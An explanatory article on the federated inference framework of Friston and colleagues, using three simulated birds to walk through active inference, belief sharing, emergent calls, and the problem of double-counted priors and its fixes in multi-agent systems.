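# Federated inference and belief sharing: Karl Friston and colleagues' framework for groups of active-inference agents

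## What is federated inference, and what ideas does it rest on?

Federated inference is a way for several agents, each with a partial view of the same world, to pool their beliefs about it. The usual example is three birds keeping watch for a predator. They sit back to back, so each sees about a third of the horizon, and a hawk that one bird sees clearly may be invisible to the other two. If each bird calls out where it thinks the hawk is and how sure it is, all three can learn more than any of them could alone.

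The birds and the name both come from *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which went online on 5 December 2023 and came out in the January 2024 issue of *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews*. Karl Friston, the first of its eleven authors, is a neuroscientist at University College London. Several of the others worked at the company VERSES AI, which had already proposed networks of communicating agents in a 2022 white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*.

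The framework applies active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives, learns and acts to minimise a quantity called free energy under its own model of the world. A "belief" here is a probability distribution, which a thermostat or a few lines of code could hold. The theory does not require real birds to calculate free energy. Lyons and Gottfried (2026) make this point about human tasters in *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, where they argue that the mathematics may describe and predict what people do without anybody computing free energy in their head.

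### How one bird forms a belief

A bird can't see through a hedge, so whether a hawk is sitting behind it is a hidden state, which the bird must infer from what it can observe. To do this, the bird needs a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce observations.

Before hearing anything, the bird gives a 20% probability to a hawk being there, which is its prior. It also has a likelihood, which is how probable an observation is under each hypothesis. A hawk would make the hedge rustle 80% of the time, and with no hawk the wind would still do so 30% of the time. When the hedge rustles, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for "hawk" and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "no hawk". These add up to 0.40, the overall probability of a rustle, which statisticians call the evidence. Dividing 0.16 by 0.40 gives the posterior, the belief after the observation, which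 is a 40% probability of a hawk.

So the rustle doubles the probability of a hawk, but a hawk is still less likely than not because the prior was low. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test catches 95% of those who have it but also flags 15% of those who don't. A patient who tests positive has only about a 6% chance of being ill. Because the posterior depends so much on the prior, a bird that broadcasts its posterior is also broadcasting its prior.

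### Variational free energy

With two hypotheses this is easy. The trouble is the evidence, which requires a sum over every possible combination of hidden causes. De Vries points out that 80 unknowns with ten possible values each already mean a sum of 10^80 terms. Variational inference avoids the sum. The agent starts from some candidate belief Q(s) about the hidden state s, scores it, and adjusts it until the score stops falling. The score is the variational free energy F, and one can write it in two ways:

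F = (divergence of Q(s) from the true posterior P(s given o)) − ln P(o)

F = complexity − accuracy

In the first form, o is the observation, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The term −ln P(o) is the surprise, which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. Surprise doesn't depend on Q, so the only way to lower F is to bring Q closer to the true posterior. Because the divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprise.

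That form explains why minimising F works, but the agent can't use it to compute F, because it contains the posterior the agent is trying to find. The second form avoids this problem because its two terms, complexity and accuracy, depend only on Q, the prior and the likelihood, all of which the agent has. Complexity is the divergence of Q from the prior, or how far the agent has moved its belief. Accuracy is the average log-likelihood of the observation under Q, or how well the new belief accounts for what the agent observed. The two forms are equal because the joint probability of state and observation can be written as either posterior times evidence or likelihood times prior.

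The hedge shows the trade. Here are three beliefs the bird might settle on after the rustle, with the scores in natural units and rounded:

| Belief in a hawk after the rustle | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Divergence from true posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (ignores the rustle) | 0 | −1.008 | 1.008 | 0.092 |
| 40% (Bayes' rule) | 0.105 | −0.812 | 0.916 | 0 |
| 80% (panics) | 0.832 | −0.419 | 1.251 | 0.335 |

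Panic explains the rustle best but has the highest free energy because its complexity is so high. Free energy is lowest at the belief Bayes' rule gave, where it equals the surprise, −ln 0.40 = 0.916. Only the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors is zero there, so Friston and colleagues are mistaken when they write that free energy is zero once the two match.

In larger problems, the agent searches only among simple candidate beliefs and finds the best of them, which may not be close to the true posterior. This is why the method is called approximate Bayesian inference.

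### Choosing where to look

Variational free energy scores a belief about something the bird has already heard. To choose an action the bird needs a score for observations that haven't arrived yet, and for this the theory uses expected free energy, G:

G(action) = − (expected information gain) − (expected log-preference for the outcomes)

A lower score is better, and both terms carry a minus sign, so an action scores well if the agent expects it to be informative, to bring outcomes the agent prefers, or both. The signs can confuse readers. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) prints the information term without its minus sign, although it labels the term as negative.

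Information gain is the expected divergence between what the agent would believe after an action and what it believes now. Suppose a bird with perfect eyesight and no preference about what it sees can either hop up and look behind the hedge, where it believes there is a 40% chance of a hawk, or look again at the open lawn, where it believes the chance is 1%. The expected gain is 0.67 natural units for the hedge and only 0.06 for the lawn, because the bird is less certain what is behind the hedge. G is therefore −0.67 for the hedge and −0.06 for the lawn, and the bird favours the hedge because its G is lower. Friston and colleagues turn these scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates −G and normalises. In its simplest form, this function would send the bird to the hedge about 65% of the time.

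The agent looks where it is uncertain and expects looking to reduce that uncertainty. If fog made the view behind the hedge look the same with or without a hawk, the expected information gain would be zero, however unsure the bird was.

Preferences can change where the bird looks. The theory represents them as a probability distribution over observations, so the agent expects to see what it wants to see. Suppose the bird's preferences put 90% on seeing no hawk and 10% on seeing one. Then G is 0.31 for the hedge and 0.07 for the lawn, and the bird looks at the lawn. A strong enough dislike of seeing hawks makes the bird look away from them, at least when it plans only one step ahead. With a longer plan, it could take into account the benefit of escaping. This problem doesn't arise in the 2023 simulations, where expected information gain alone determines where the birds look.

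### Where one agent ends and another begins

All of this assumed that the bird has an inside and an outside. Active inference defines the boundary between them as a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between an agent and its surroundings passes. For a bird, the blanket consists of what reaches its senses and what it does. If you knew both completely, learning where the hawk was would tell you nothing more about the state of the bird's brain.

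Because of the blanket between them, the birds have to communicate through signals they can observe. Friston and colleagues first define federated inference in the mathematically simplest way, by adding one bird's internal messages directly into another's calculation. They then object that this "dissolves the notion of an individual agent", because two agents with direct access to each other's internal states have no blanket between them. In their solution, one bird's belief produces a call, which another bird hears and treats as an observation like any other. To do this, the listener needs a likelihood for calls, meaning how probable a given call is if, for example, the hawk is to the north.

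Philosophers and modellers disagree about what a Markov blanket is. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, credit Bruineberg and colleagues with separating "Pearl blankets", a statistician's device for simplifying a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They agree that it is dangerous to argue from the device to the boundary. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, address the practical objection that many interesting systems seem to have several blankets, and that things like flames and organisms have boundaries that move. They reply that earlier work treated blankets as static, and that a moving blanket can follow a moving object. The dispute matters little for the three birds, because the programmer decides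 in advance which variables belong to which bird. It would matter much more to anyone claiming that a flock, or a network of machines, is itself an agent.

### Inference, learning and selection

Friston and colleagues run the same minimisation at three speeds. The fastest is inference, which updates beliefs about hidden states, such as where the hawk is now. The hedge example required only inference.

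Learning is slower and changes the parameters of the model, such as what a particular call tends to mean. Lyons and Gottfried illustrate the difference with wine. A taster who smells ripe pineapple in a glass of Chablis may infer that the bottle comes from a warm year. After tasting many bottles of known vintage, she may learn that warm years affect Chablis differently than she thought. For the birds, the parameters are counts of how often each observation has occurred with each state, so a bird that keeps hearing one call while a hawk is in the north gradually links the two.

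Selection determines the model's structure, meaning which links between states and observations should exist. It starts with a model that allows every link and removes those that don't improve the model enough to justify the added complexity. It does this by changing the priors over the parameters. The method, Bayesian model reduction, can score a simpler model without going through the data again.

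Expected free energy also guides the two slower processes, which is the less familiar part of the proposal. An ordinary Bayesian learner updates its counts after every observation, whereas these agents weigh each update by whether it would make the link between states and observations more informative. In selection, the agent instead proposes new priors because they would lower expected free energy, then weights them by whether they also lower variational free energy on the data it has seen. The preference for a sharp, predictable mapping is therefore built in from the start, which matters when interpreting the common language that the simulated birds later develop.

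### Why this is not federated learning

Federated inference is easily confused with federated learning, a much better established technique. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, trace federated learning to around 2016 and describe its use at Google, where it trains the next-word predictions of a phone keyboard. In the standard arrangement, each phone improves a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the change to a server, which combines the changes from many phones into one better model. The aim is to keep the raw text on the phone, and Daly and colleagues now want to define the field by its privacy guarantees.

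In terms of the three speeds, federated learning pools the results of learning, which are changes to a model's parameters. Federated inference pools the results of inference, which are beliefs about the present state of the world ("probably north, fairly sure") that may be out of date a second later. The birds have no server and no private data to protect, and each already has a model or is learning one from its own experience.

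Friston and colleagues present their scheme as a "more liberal notion" of federated learning and suggest that it could protect privacy. They argue that outsiders would find it hard to understand agents that invent their own code, and that agents could obtain differential privacy, a formal limit on what a released result reveals about any one participant, by sharing only aggregate counts. However, aggregation alone doesn't establish differential privacy. Daly and colleagues record that the early federated systems aggregated their updates but offered no formal anonymity; the guarantees came when engineers added calibrated noise. Friston and colleagues' 2023 paper doesn't test the idea.

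### The condition everything depends on

Belief sharing works only if the agents already share part of their generative model, or come to share it. A call meaning "location three" doesn't help a bird that divides up the horizon differently, and it may mislead that bird, which will update on it with full confidence. Friston and colleagues therefore require one agent's beliefs to correspond to another's, at least for the states they communicate about. The hawk's position qualifies if every bird describes it in the same external frame of reference. The birds don't broadcast where they are looking, so their beliefs about that needn't correspond.

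The birds also need a common mapping from beliefs to calls, and a channel that doesn't distort the calls. Friston and colleagues note that animals adapted to talking on land would have trouble under water.

The simulations treat these requirements differently. The authors give the agents the mapping from beliefs to calls at first, and in later runs the agents learn it or develop it from nothing. But the authors supply the list of possible locations, and the frame that makes location three the same place for everyone, from the beginning, so the birds only work out a vocabulary for a world they already divide up in the same way. The authors think agents with self-centred frames could manage with individual mappings, but they leave that for others to try.

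## How do the agents share beliefs, and what did the simulations show?

The simplest way for one bird to share a belief is to put it straight into another bird's calculation, and Friston and colleagues begin there. Each simulated bird keeps a score for every place where the hawk might be. The score is a log probability, which the bird gets by adding what it has just observed to what it expected from the step before. (When it looks back over an episode, it also adds what later observations imply.) A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Under direct sharing, each bird also adds the other birds' scores to its own:

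belief of one bird = softmax(its own log belief + the sum of the other birds' log beliefs)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose the hawk must be at A or B, and each bird starts by giving each place a 50% chance. Bird 1 sees something four times as probable if the hawk is at A as if it is at B, so its odds are 4:1 and it gives A 80%. Bird 2 has weaker evidence, 2:1, and gives A 67%. Bird 3 is facing the wrong way and stays at 50%. Their log odds are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, which add up to 2.08, or odds of 8:1. After sharing their beliefs, all three birds give A 89%. A single bird that saw both pieces of evidence would reach the same figure, as long as the two were independent.

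This works so neatly only because the prior was even. Çatal and colleagues show that birds starting from the same uneven prior count it more than once. Friston and colleagues recognise that sharing beliefs also shares priors. They contrast their rule with ordinary Bayesian updating, under which birds with different priors would hold different beliefs, and liken the consensus to a "hive mind". They also prove that the rule minimises the group's joint free energy. But every other bird's full belief already counts as evidence in that quantity, so the proof doesn't show that Bayes' rule would give the same consensus.

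### From shared scores to calls

Because direct sharing would remove the Markov blanket between the birds, Friston and colleagues give each bird a sense of hearing, with a separate channel for each thing the birds talk about, and a table that gives the probability of each call for each location. A bird uses the same table to speak and to listen. If the table is an identity matrix, so that location three always goes with call three, the belief passes through unchanged, and what the listener hears adds exactly the same terms to its scores as direct sharing did. Any other one-to-one table, such as one that pairs location three with call seven, works equally well if all the birds use it.

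A call in this model carries much more information than a word. Bird 1 transmits "80% A, 20% B" rather than just "A". Friston and colleagues imagine a bird encoding these probabilities in the loudness of different frequencies.

A blurred table weakens the message both when one bird calls and when the other interprets the call. Suppose there are two calls and each fits its own location 90% of the time. Bird 1's 80% belief becomes a call that is 74% "A", and a listener with no other information decodes it as a 69% belief, so the odds fall from 4:1 to about 2.2:1. A completely flat table transmits nothing, and the paper uses one to switch communication off.

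The authors write that each bird hears a "probabilistic mixture" of what the others broadcast. This is misleading, since a mixture in statistics is a weighted average and their formula multiplies. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, treat averaging and multiplying as separate ways of combining opinions, and the results can be far apart:

| Bird 1's belief in A | Bird 2's belief in A | Average | Product, normalised |
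|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 99% | 20% | 60% | 96% |

Multiplying the birds' beliefs, unlike averaging them, can make the group more confident than its most confident member, which is what you'd want if each bird has private evidence. A bird that knows nothing also has no effect on the product, whereas it pulls an average towards 50%.

The rule gives more weight to confident birds, which Friston and colleagues describe as speaking "loudly and clearly". But it doesn't account for how often each bird has been right, so a confident bird that is mistaken can mislead the group. In the last row, one bird is mistakenly 99% sure of B while two others each have 4:1 evidence for A, and the group ends up about 86% sure of B.

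The simulated birds don't hear their own calls. If they did, each would count its own belief twice. Friston and colleagues compare this to the way an animal's brain damps down sensations that the animal itself produces.

### Three birds follow a visitor

In the first simulation, a visitor stands still or circles the three birds through nine locations. The visitor may be close or further off. It may be a friend or a foe, but a bird can tell which only when the visitor is close. Each bird sees what is in front of it and can look to its left or right. The birds broadcast the visitor's location, its distance and whether it is friendly, but not where they are looking.

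The birds cannot see motion, so each bird has to infer the visitor's direction from where the visitor was a moment ago. Direction matters for communication because all the birds call at the same instant as new observations arrive, which makes each call a prediction from the previous step. A bird that has the direction wrong will broadcast the wrong location.

Friston and colleagues ran the same eight steps, about two seconds of simulated time, with and without calls. The visitor starts at location one, in front of bird 1, and moves clockwise. It comes into bird 2's view at step three and bird 3's at step five. Without calls, bird 3 has only a vague idea of where the visitor is until it sees the visitor at step five. With calls, it has settled on the location by step three and can turn towards the visitor in advance.

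Communication generally lowered the birds' free energy. Bird 1 had less to gain from it, since it could see the visitor from the start. At step three, its free energy was slightly higher with communication, and the authors suggest that the other two birds had distracted it.

Friston and colleagues also convert bird 3's calculations into simulated nerve signals, including an early, strong burst of dopamine when the bird can hear the others. In their theory, dopamine tracks changes in how confident an animal is about what to do next. The simulated burst is a prediction that researchers could test in animals, but it isn't independent evidence for the model, because the same equations produce both the beliefs and the signals.

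All three birds look towards the same place, which does little harm when there is one visitor to follow but would be a poor way to search. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, point out that the 2023 scheme aims at agreement about the current state and doesn't divide exploration among the agents. If two birds both give a 40% chance to a hawk behind the hedge from earlier, each expects to gain 0.67 natural units of information by looking. If both look and see perfectly, the pair still gains only 0.67, because they learn the same thing. Wu and colleagues have robots commit to their plans one after another, each announcing the evidence it expects to collect, so that the next robot can go where there is still something to find out.

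### How a young bird learns the calls

The tracking run depended on a table the authors supplied. To test whether a bird could learn this table, they added a child that sees and hears the same things as one parent but starts with a flat table, in which every call fits every location equally well.

The table holds the child's tallies of calls and locations, known as Dirichlet counts. Every cell starts at one, so with nine possible calls, the child gives call three a probability of 1/9, or 11%, when the visitor is at location three. If it sees the visitor there and hears call three, that cell goes up to two and the probability becomes 2/10, or 20%. After ten such experiences, the probability is 11/19, or 58%. If the child isn't sure where the visitor is, or the call is vague, it spreads the new count over several cells in proportion to their probabilities. These figures assume that the child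 adds each count in full and forgets nothing. In the simulation, it adds only a fraction of each count, and that fraction is larger when the addition would sharpen the table more.

If a bird's counts only grew, it would be almost unable to learn in old age, so Friston and colleagues add forgetting. They limit the effective number of experiences a bird retains to 32. At each full update, the bird multiplies all its counts by 32/33, so an experience from 32 updates ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one. Recent calls therefore have the most influence, which they describe as making the birds young and impressionable.

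By Friston and colleagues' formula, the counts in a table should settle at a total of 32. But a nine-by-nine table of ones already totals 81, and in a later run single cells reach about 80. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, and the limit may work differently in their code than in the formula. Anyone trying to reproduce the speed of learning from the equations alone would have to resolve this first.

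The child had almost finished learning after 32 episodes of 16 steps each, about two minutes of simulated time. It then replaced its parent, and the next parent got a child. This continued until children had replaced all the original birds. In the fourth generation the tables were nearly identical to those in the first, although the calls for distance and friendliness had become slightly blurred. The calls for friendliness probably blurred because in some episodes the visitor never came close enough for any bird to tell whether it was friendly.

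No child inherited any information about the calls, so the code survived through learning alone. But this was an easy test, because the first child learned among fluent speakers and already had a working model of what it saw. Four generations are also too few to show whether small losses of precision in the code would build up.

### How three birds invent a code

In the next simulation, none of the three birds knew the code at the start. Each began with counts of one plus some random noise, so a call meant little, and meant something slightly different to each bird. They then went through 512 episodes together.

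A code can grow out of this because each bird uses one table for both speaking and listening. Suppose the noise in one bird's table happens to favour call seven for location five. When that bird thinks the visitor is there, its broadcast leans slightly towards call seven. If the others also think the visitor is at location five, they add to their own counts for that pairing and start to lean towards call seven too, so a chance preference grows into a shared convention.

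By about 128 episodes the three tables were nearly identical. By the end every location had its own call, except that locations five and six shared call seven. The calls then carried about two natural units of information about location, close to the 2.04 expected when nine locations are equally common and two of them share a call. Nine separate calls would carry 2.20. The birds also had more and more episodes in which their free energy was low, meaning that they understood what was going on around them. Their code differed from the one in the earlier simulations, so a bird from one group couldn't have talked to a bird from the other.

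The tables are this clean because the birds, besides counting, use Bayesian model reduction to weaken links they don't need. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, show that one can score a simpler model using only the counts before and after learning. For example, a bird might start with a count of one for each of two possible calls at some location, then hear call seven eight times and call two never, leaving counts of nine and one. The model that allowed both calls gave call seven a probability of 1/2 the first time, 2/3 the second, and so on up to 8/9, and these multiply to 1/9. A model that allowed only call seven would have given the whole sequence a probability of one, so it is nine times better supported, a difference of 2.2 natural units of log evidence. If the bird had heard call two even once, it could not have removed that link completely, because the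 simpler model would have given a probability of zero to something that had happened.

In the simulation, a bird moves towards slightly sharper starting counts, as far as the evidence supports them, rather than deleting a link all at once.

The same kind of pruning also worked on real images of handwritten digits, though the effect was small. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues removed 65,448 of a model's roughly 2.3 million parameters, or about 3%, and accuracy went from 96.12% to 96.14%.

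The sharpness of the invented code is unsurprising given the built-in preference for sharp mappings, which Friston and colleagues say their selection method is guaranteed to find. The birds still had to agree on a code, since each could have ended up with a sharp mapping that the other two didn't share. Friston and colleagues don't report a run without the preference, so it's hard to say how much of the agreement depends on it.

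Model reduction also limits what the birds can invent, because it can compare a model only with simpler versions of that model. The birds could use one call for two locations, but they could not add a tenth call or a new kind of thing to talk about.

### Learning to see by listening

The last simulation reversed the earlier problem. All three birds knew the calls, but one of them, a novice, did not know how what it saw related to the visitor's location. Its visual counts started at one plus random noise.

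After about 64 episodes the novice's inferences were indistinguishable from those of its teachers. Friston and colleagues then repeated the run with a novice that couldn't use the calls. They set all its hearing counts to 64, which made the table flat and very hard to change. After 512 episodes this bird still hadn't learned to make sense of what it saw.

The difference is large, but roughly what one would expect from learning with and without labels. A novice that hears "location three" while seeing a blur on its left knows which cell of its visual table to add to. A deaf novice has to guess where the visitor is from the same table it is trying to learn. The teachers also already had the correct model and always reported what they believed. The simulations didn't test how the novice fares when one of its teachers is confidently wrong, which would be more informative because the sharing rule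 gives that teacher the most weight.

### What the simulated birds never face

The birds' world is tiny, with only 108 possible combinations of nine locations, two distances, two dispositions and three directions of gaze. Friston and colleagues specified by hand how these produce what the birds see. There is never more than one visitor. The birds stay where they are, share the same rules about how visitors move, and call constantly without any penalty, such as being overheard by a predator.

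The birds are also honest, because each one chooses only where to look. Its call follows automatically from its belief, so it can't keep quiet, exaggerate or lie. Friston and colleagues mention another design, in which a bird would choose its call by expected free energy, as it chooses any other action, but they set it aside to keep things simple. The birds would also have no motive to deceive. They have no preferences about what they observe, so they don't compete for food, and none would benefit if another looked the wrong way.

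The paper appears to show a single run for each condition, without averages or error bars. This matters little for the eight-step tracking example, which is meant to illustrate a mechanism, but it matters more for the invented code, because that run began with random numbers. With different starting numbers, the birds might have merged different locations, taken much longer, or left one bird out of the agreement, and a single run can't show how often that would happen. The tracking example also compares calls only with silence, so it shows that hearing from the others helps, but not that broadcasting whole beliefs is better than broadcasting what a bird has just seen.

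Friston and colleagues suggest two possible ways to test theories of this kind with evidence from birds. Japanese tits combine different notes to tell each other what kind of predator is near, and some nerve cells in young songbirds respond selectively to the songs the birds have learned. The researchers don't fit their model to data from either example.

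## When does sharing beliefs mislead the group, and can that be repaired?

Suppose two birds both think there is a 60% chance that the hawk is at A and a 40% chance that it is at B. They have the same reason, perhaps that hawks in the area usually hunt from A, and neither has seen or heard anything today. Under the 2023 sharing rule, each bird multiplies its own odds of 1.5:1 by the other's, which gives 2.25:1, or 69%. A second exchange takes both birds to 84% and a third to 96%, although they have learned nothing about the hawk. Three birds would reach 97% after two exchanges.

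Sharing posteriors can make the group overconfident because each posterior contains the sender's prior. Birds with a common prior count it again each time they share, as if every copy were separate information. This also happens when they have evidence. Suppose the prior favours A by 60:40, bird 1 sees something that favours A by 4:1, and bird 2 sees something that favours it by 2:1. Their posteriors are 6:1 and 3:1, which multiply to 18:1, or 95%. The correct answer uses the prior only once, giving 1.5 × 4 × 2 = 12:1, or 92%. Dividing 18 by the extra copy of the prior, 1.5, gives the correct odds.

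That error is small, but when the prior favours the wrong location, counting it twice can reverse the conclusion. If both birds start at 20% for A and each then gets independent evidence favouring A by 3:1, they should reach 69%. Multiplying their posteriors gives 36%, so they would keep looking for the hawk at B.

In the 2023 simulations the birds don't hear their own calls, but this prevents only the most direct feedback. Bird 2 adds bird 1's belief to its own and sends the result back, so the birds count evidence as well as priors more than once. Starting from an even prior, a single 4:1 sighting by bird 1 puts both birds at 4:1 after one exchange, 16:1 after two and 256:1 after three. *Diffusion as Prior Construction*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this "data incest", a term from engineering. A changing world slows the process but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the hawk had a one in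 ten chance of switching places before each exchange, the two birds that began at 60% would still climb to 66%, 73% and 83%.

Friston and colleagues pooled priors knowingly, as their remark about a hive mind shows, and doing so is sometimes right. If each bird's 60% came from a different experience, the two priors would be separate pieces of information and 69% would be correct. But a listener can't tell from a call meaning "60%" where the 60% came from. The 2023 simulations don't show how much this matters. The birds started with even priors, and Friston and colleagues don't compare the birds' beliefs with the exact posterior for the pooled evidence, so some of the birds' confidence may have come from recycling.

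### Echo chambers and self-doubt

Çatal and five colleagues at VERSES seem to have been the first to test the sharing rule for this fault. One of them, Tim Verbelen, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. Their agents move around a network of locations, looking for a stationary object. An agent at the object's location sees it 80% of the time, and an agent elsewhere has a 20% chance of a false alarm. Each agent receives the others' full posteriors about where the object is.

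In one simulation, two agents begin with a slight belief that the object is at location 11 or 13. The researchers restrict the agents' movement so that they can't collect more evidence, but the agents still become more confident in those two locations. Çatal and colleagues call this an echo chamber, and they report that agents usually stay stuck in one unless they all change their beliefs enough at the same time.

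In another simulation, four agents can move freely but start with a strong false belief that the object is at location 1. All four eventually go there and repeatedly fail to see the object, yet they can't rule the location out because what they hear from the others outweighs what they see. The researchers call this self-doubt.

Suppose, in a smaller example, that there are two locations and four agents each give location 1 a 90% chance. All four look there and see nothing. With Çatal and colleagues' sensor, each empty view is 4:1 evidence against location 1, so each agent's own probability drops to 69%. Together, the four views should bring the probability down to 3%. But if the agents multiply their posteriors, they get 96%, which is higher than the 90% they started with.

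Çatal and colleagues put the false beliefs in by hand, to represent what might build up over a long run. Their two cases therefore show that agents can't recover from such beliefs, but not how often the beliefs would arise.

### Sending only what is new

Çatal and colleagues' remedy is likelihood sharing, in which an agent leaves its prior out of the message and sends only how likely its latest observation is under each possible hidden state. In the example with the 60:40 prior, bird 1 would send 4:1 and bird 2 would send 2:1. Each bird would combine both ratios with its own prior, counted once, and reach 12:1. A bird with nothing new to report would send even odds, which would leave the other bird's belief unchanged.

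When Çatal and colleagues reran both simulations with likelihood sharing, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared. They then ran each method five times on every combination of starting positions and object locations, and counted how often either of two agents found the object. Likelihood sharing did about as well as naive belief sharing, and both did better than no communication. On this measure, the improved performance they report in their introduction is an improvement over no communication, not over the method they criticise.

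One likely reason is that the agents in the broader test had no strong false belief to correct. The measure also records only whether an agent found the object, so it would not detect overconfidence in a pair that happened to look in the right place.

Likelihood sharing has drawbacks too. A bird that has watched the same valley for years can't pass on what it knows to a newcomer, because that knowledge is in its prior. A listener that misses a call also loses the evidence in it, whereas a bird that broadcasts its posterior would include that evidence in its next call.

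### Fusing beliefs exactly

There is a way to pass on accumulated knowledge and still count the prior once. Wang, Wu and Imani (2025), in *Federated Posterior Sharing for Multi-Agent Systems in Uncertain Environments*, designed a method for teams doing things like search and rescue, in which agents learn separately for a while and then combine their posteriors. They report that it was more accurate than several existing methods, particularly when the agents started with different priors. Wu and colleagues, a 2026 team that includes two of the same researchers, describe the rule, for n agents, as

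fused belief ∝ (product of the n posteriors) ÷ (common belief)^(n − 1)

where the common belief is the one all the agents held after they last synchronised. The proof is short. Assume that the agents' data are independent once the true state of the environment is fixed. A computer with everyone's data would then multiply the common belief by each agent's likelihood. By Bayes' rule, each likelihood is proportional to that agent's posterior divided by the common belief. Substituting this in gives n posteriors divided by n copies of the common belief and multiplied by one, which leaves n − 1 copies to divide by. The result becomes the common belief for the next round, and the argument repeats.

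Wu and colleagues prefer an equivalent version that uses addition. Each robot sends only the change in its belief since the last synchronisation, and every robot adds these changes to the common belief. This amounts to likelihood sharing for a whole batch of observations. It also handles lost messages better, because adding whichever changes arrive still gives a valid posterior, while dividing by an out-of-date common belief can produce impossible results such as negative counts. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to work on sensor networks published in 1994, so engineers knew how to avoid this kind of double counting long before 2023.

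How much the correction helps depends on the prior. Wu and colleagues tested it in RockSample, a game in which rovers decide which rocks are worth collecting. With three rovers, eight rocks and a correct prior that half the rocks were good, teams using naive and exact fusion both earned an average reward of 31.4, though naive fusion made the rovers' beliefs less accurate. When the researchers gave the rovers a false prior that only about 18% of the rocks were good, teams earned 30.9 with exact fusion and 26.5 with naive fusion, and their beliefs were 95% and 72% accurate, respectively. Naive fusion did worse because the rovers counted the false prior again at every synchronisation.

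### When everyone explores the same place

Robots that fuse their beliefs exactly can still duplicate each other's exploration, as the two birds did when they both looked behind the hedge. Wu and colleagues prove that the robots' combined overestimate of their information gain equals the total correlation of their planned observations, a measure of how much those observations overlap. The plans and the shared belief determine this amount before anyone moves, so combining the results better afterwards can't reduce it.

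The RockSample results support this. Under either fusion rule, two or more rovers investigated the same rock about ten times per game. When the rovers committed to plans one after another and announced them, this fell to about six times, and the reward rose to 34.2. Most of the improvement came from expecting a teammate to collect a rock, while the announcements of expected evidence did little by themselves.

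What a robot should announce also depends on the kind of belief. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and a robot plans to take one reading that is 90% accurate. The reading is equally likely to raise or lower the robot's belief that the rock is good by the same amount, so the expected change is zero. A teammate told only the expected change would predict that a second reading will yield 0.53 bits of information, when the true figure is 0.21. For yes-or-no questions, the teammate therefore has to work through the possible results of the planned reading. The expected change is enough for the counts that active-inference agents often use, under the usual approximation for information gain. It is also enough for Gaussian beliefs if the robot fixes its path in advance.

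If the robots plan only for information and calculate these gains exactly, committing in turn gets them at least half of the best possible joint gain in each round. In one foraging game, four robots that committed in turn earned 18.6, compared with 15.4 for robots that planned independently and 20.4 for a central planner that checked every combination of plans. The central planner's computing time grew about tenfold with each extra robot, and the researchers didn't run it for six. Six robots earned 28.5 by committing in turn and 21.8 by planning independently.

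The clearest test is one in which three robots map a field, such as the temperature across a room, and have nothing to collect except information. The table gives the average error of the final map, first on artificial fields and then on temperatures recorded at a laboratory in Berkeley:

| Method | Artificial fields | Real temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fusion, independent planning | 0.727 | 0.731 |
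| Exact fusion, independent planning | 0.330 | 0.589 |
| Naive fusion, coordinated planning | 0.564 | 0.684 |
| Exact fusion, coordinated planning | 0.129 | 0.354 |
| Cautious fusion, coordinated planning | 0.134 | 0.343 |
| Each robot explores the area nearest to it | 0.131 | 0.292 |
| Fixed back-and-forth sweep | 0.310 | 0.357 |

Here naive fusion did harm even when the prior was correct. It made the robots so confident that they expected to learn almost nothing more and stopped exploring. The two birds from the start of this section would have the same problem. At 60% confidence, each bird expects to gain 0.67 natural units from a perfect look at A. After three exchanges have raised its confidence to 96%, it expects to gain only 0.16. Double counting is therefore especially dangerous for active-inference agents, because it removes their reason to check their beliefs.

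The table also suggests that much simpler methods can work just as well. Giving each robot its own area matched the full scheme on the artificial fields and beat it on the real one, where the robots' model didn't fit the data. The real-field comparison used a single ten-minute window of temperatures, so it is weak evidence about real environments in general.

### What the repairs assume

All of these repairs require the agents' observations to be independent given the true state of the world. In the hedge example, one rustle raised the probability of a hawk from 20% to 40%. If two birds hear that same rustle and exchange likelihoods, they will treat it as two independent rustles and arrive at 64%. Leaving out the prior doesn't help, because this time the birds are double counting the evidence.

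To avoid this, agents would have to track where each piece of evidence came from. If each could hear only some of the others, they would also need to record what they had already added. In *Mesh Inference*, Xu (2026) proves that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, agents can match the answer a central computer would give, provided they track the origins of evidence, pass on whatever is new and have a connected network. Xu, who works for the company SYM.BOT, leaves open whether agents with more complicated models would improve their answer or reach "a confident error".

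Agents can be more cautious when nobody can trace the evidence. *Diffusion as Prior Construction* proposes that an agent blend its neighbours' beliefs into a prior before updating on its own observation, which limits false certainty. Caution normally loses some of the benefit of independent evidence, but the loss was small in the mapping experiment. The cautious rule in the table, which engineers use when they don't know how much information the robots have in common, had an error of 0.134, compared with 0.129 for exact fusion.

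The agents also need a common model. Wu and colleagues' robots start with the same prior and interpret each parameter the same way. A receiver doesn't need to know how the sender's sensors work, but it also can't detect when the sender has misjudged how accurate those sensors are. The exact results hold only for families of beliefs that keep the same mathematical form after an update. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes learned representations of belief, such as those in neural networks.

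### Sensible agents in a poor group

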